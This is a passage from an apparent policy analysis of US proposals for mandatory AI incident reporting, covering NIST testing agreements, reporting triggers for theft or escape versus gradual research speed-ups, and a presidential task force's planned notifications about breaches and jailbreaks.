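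Requiring a disclosure promise in every testing agreement could even reduce what the government learns. Developers sign these agreements voluntarily. If a company refused to discuss its research methods, the director would have to reject the whole agreement, and NIST would also lose the tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most large developers might accept the condition to keep good relations with the government, but Congress could avoid the risk by making disclosure mandatory and leaving the testing agreements unchanged.

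### Different triggers for events and trends

A trigger based on knowledge or facts is reasonable for a theft or an escape, which happens at a particular time and usually gives staff something to notice. It would work better with a duty to investigate promptly and lower penalties for late reports that a company volunteers. For AI research, quarterly figures and required tests are a better basis, because nobody then has to identify the day a gradual change became important. The developer's state of mind would still matter when officials set a penalty.

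This would burden developers more than Moran's bill would. They would have to compile figures even in quarters when nothing had changed, and the government would hold more confidential data worth stealing. Limiting the duty to a handful of companies, as ARI proposes, reduces the reporting work but not the risk of theft.

The executive branch may choose a narrower approach. President Trump's AI task force is considering mandatory incident reporting and has 120 days to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force was created on 4 October, so its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported that one of its committees will work on "early warnings and systemized notifications" from laboratories about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues".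 Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks are all security problems that someone could notice and date, so a gradual speed-up in AI research would have to come under "other issues".
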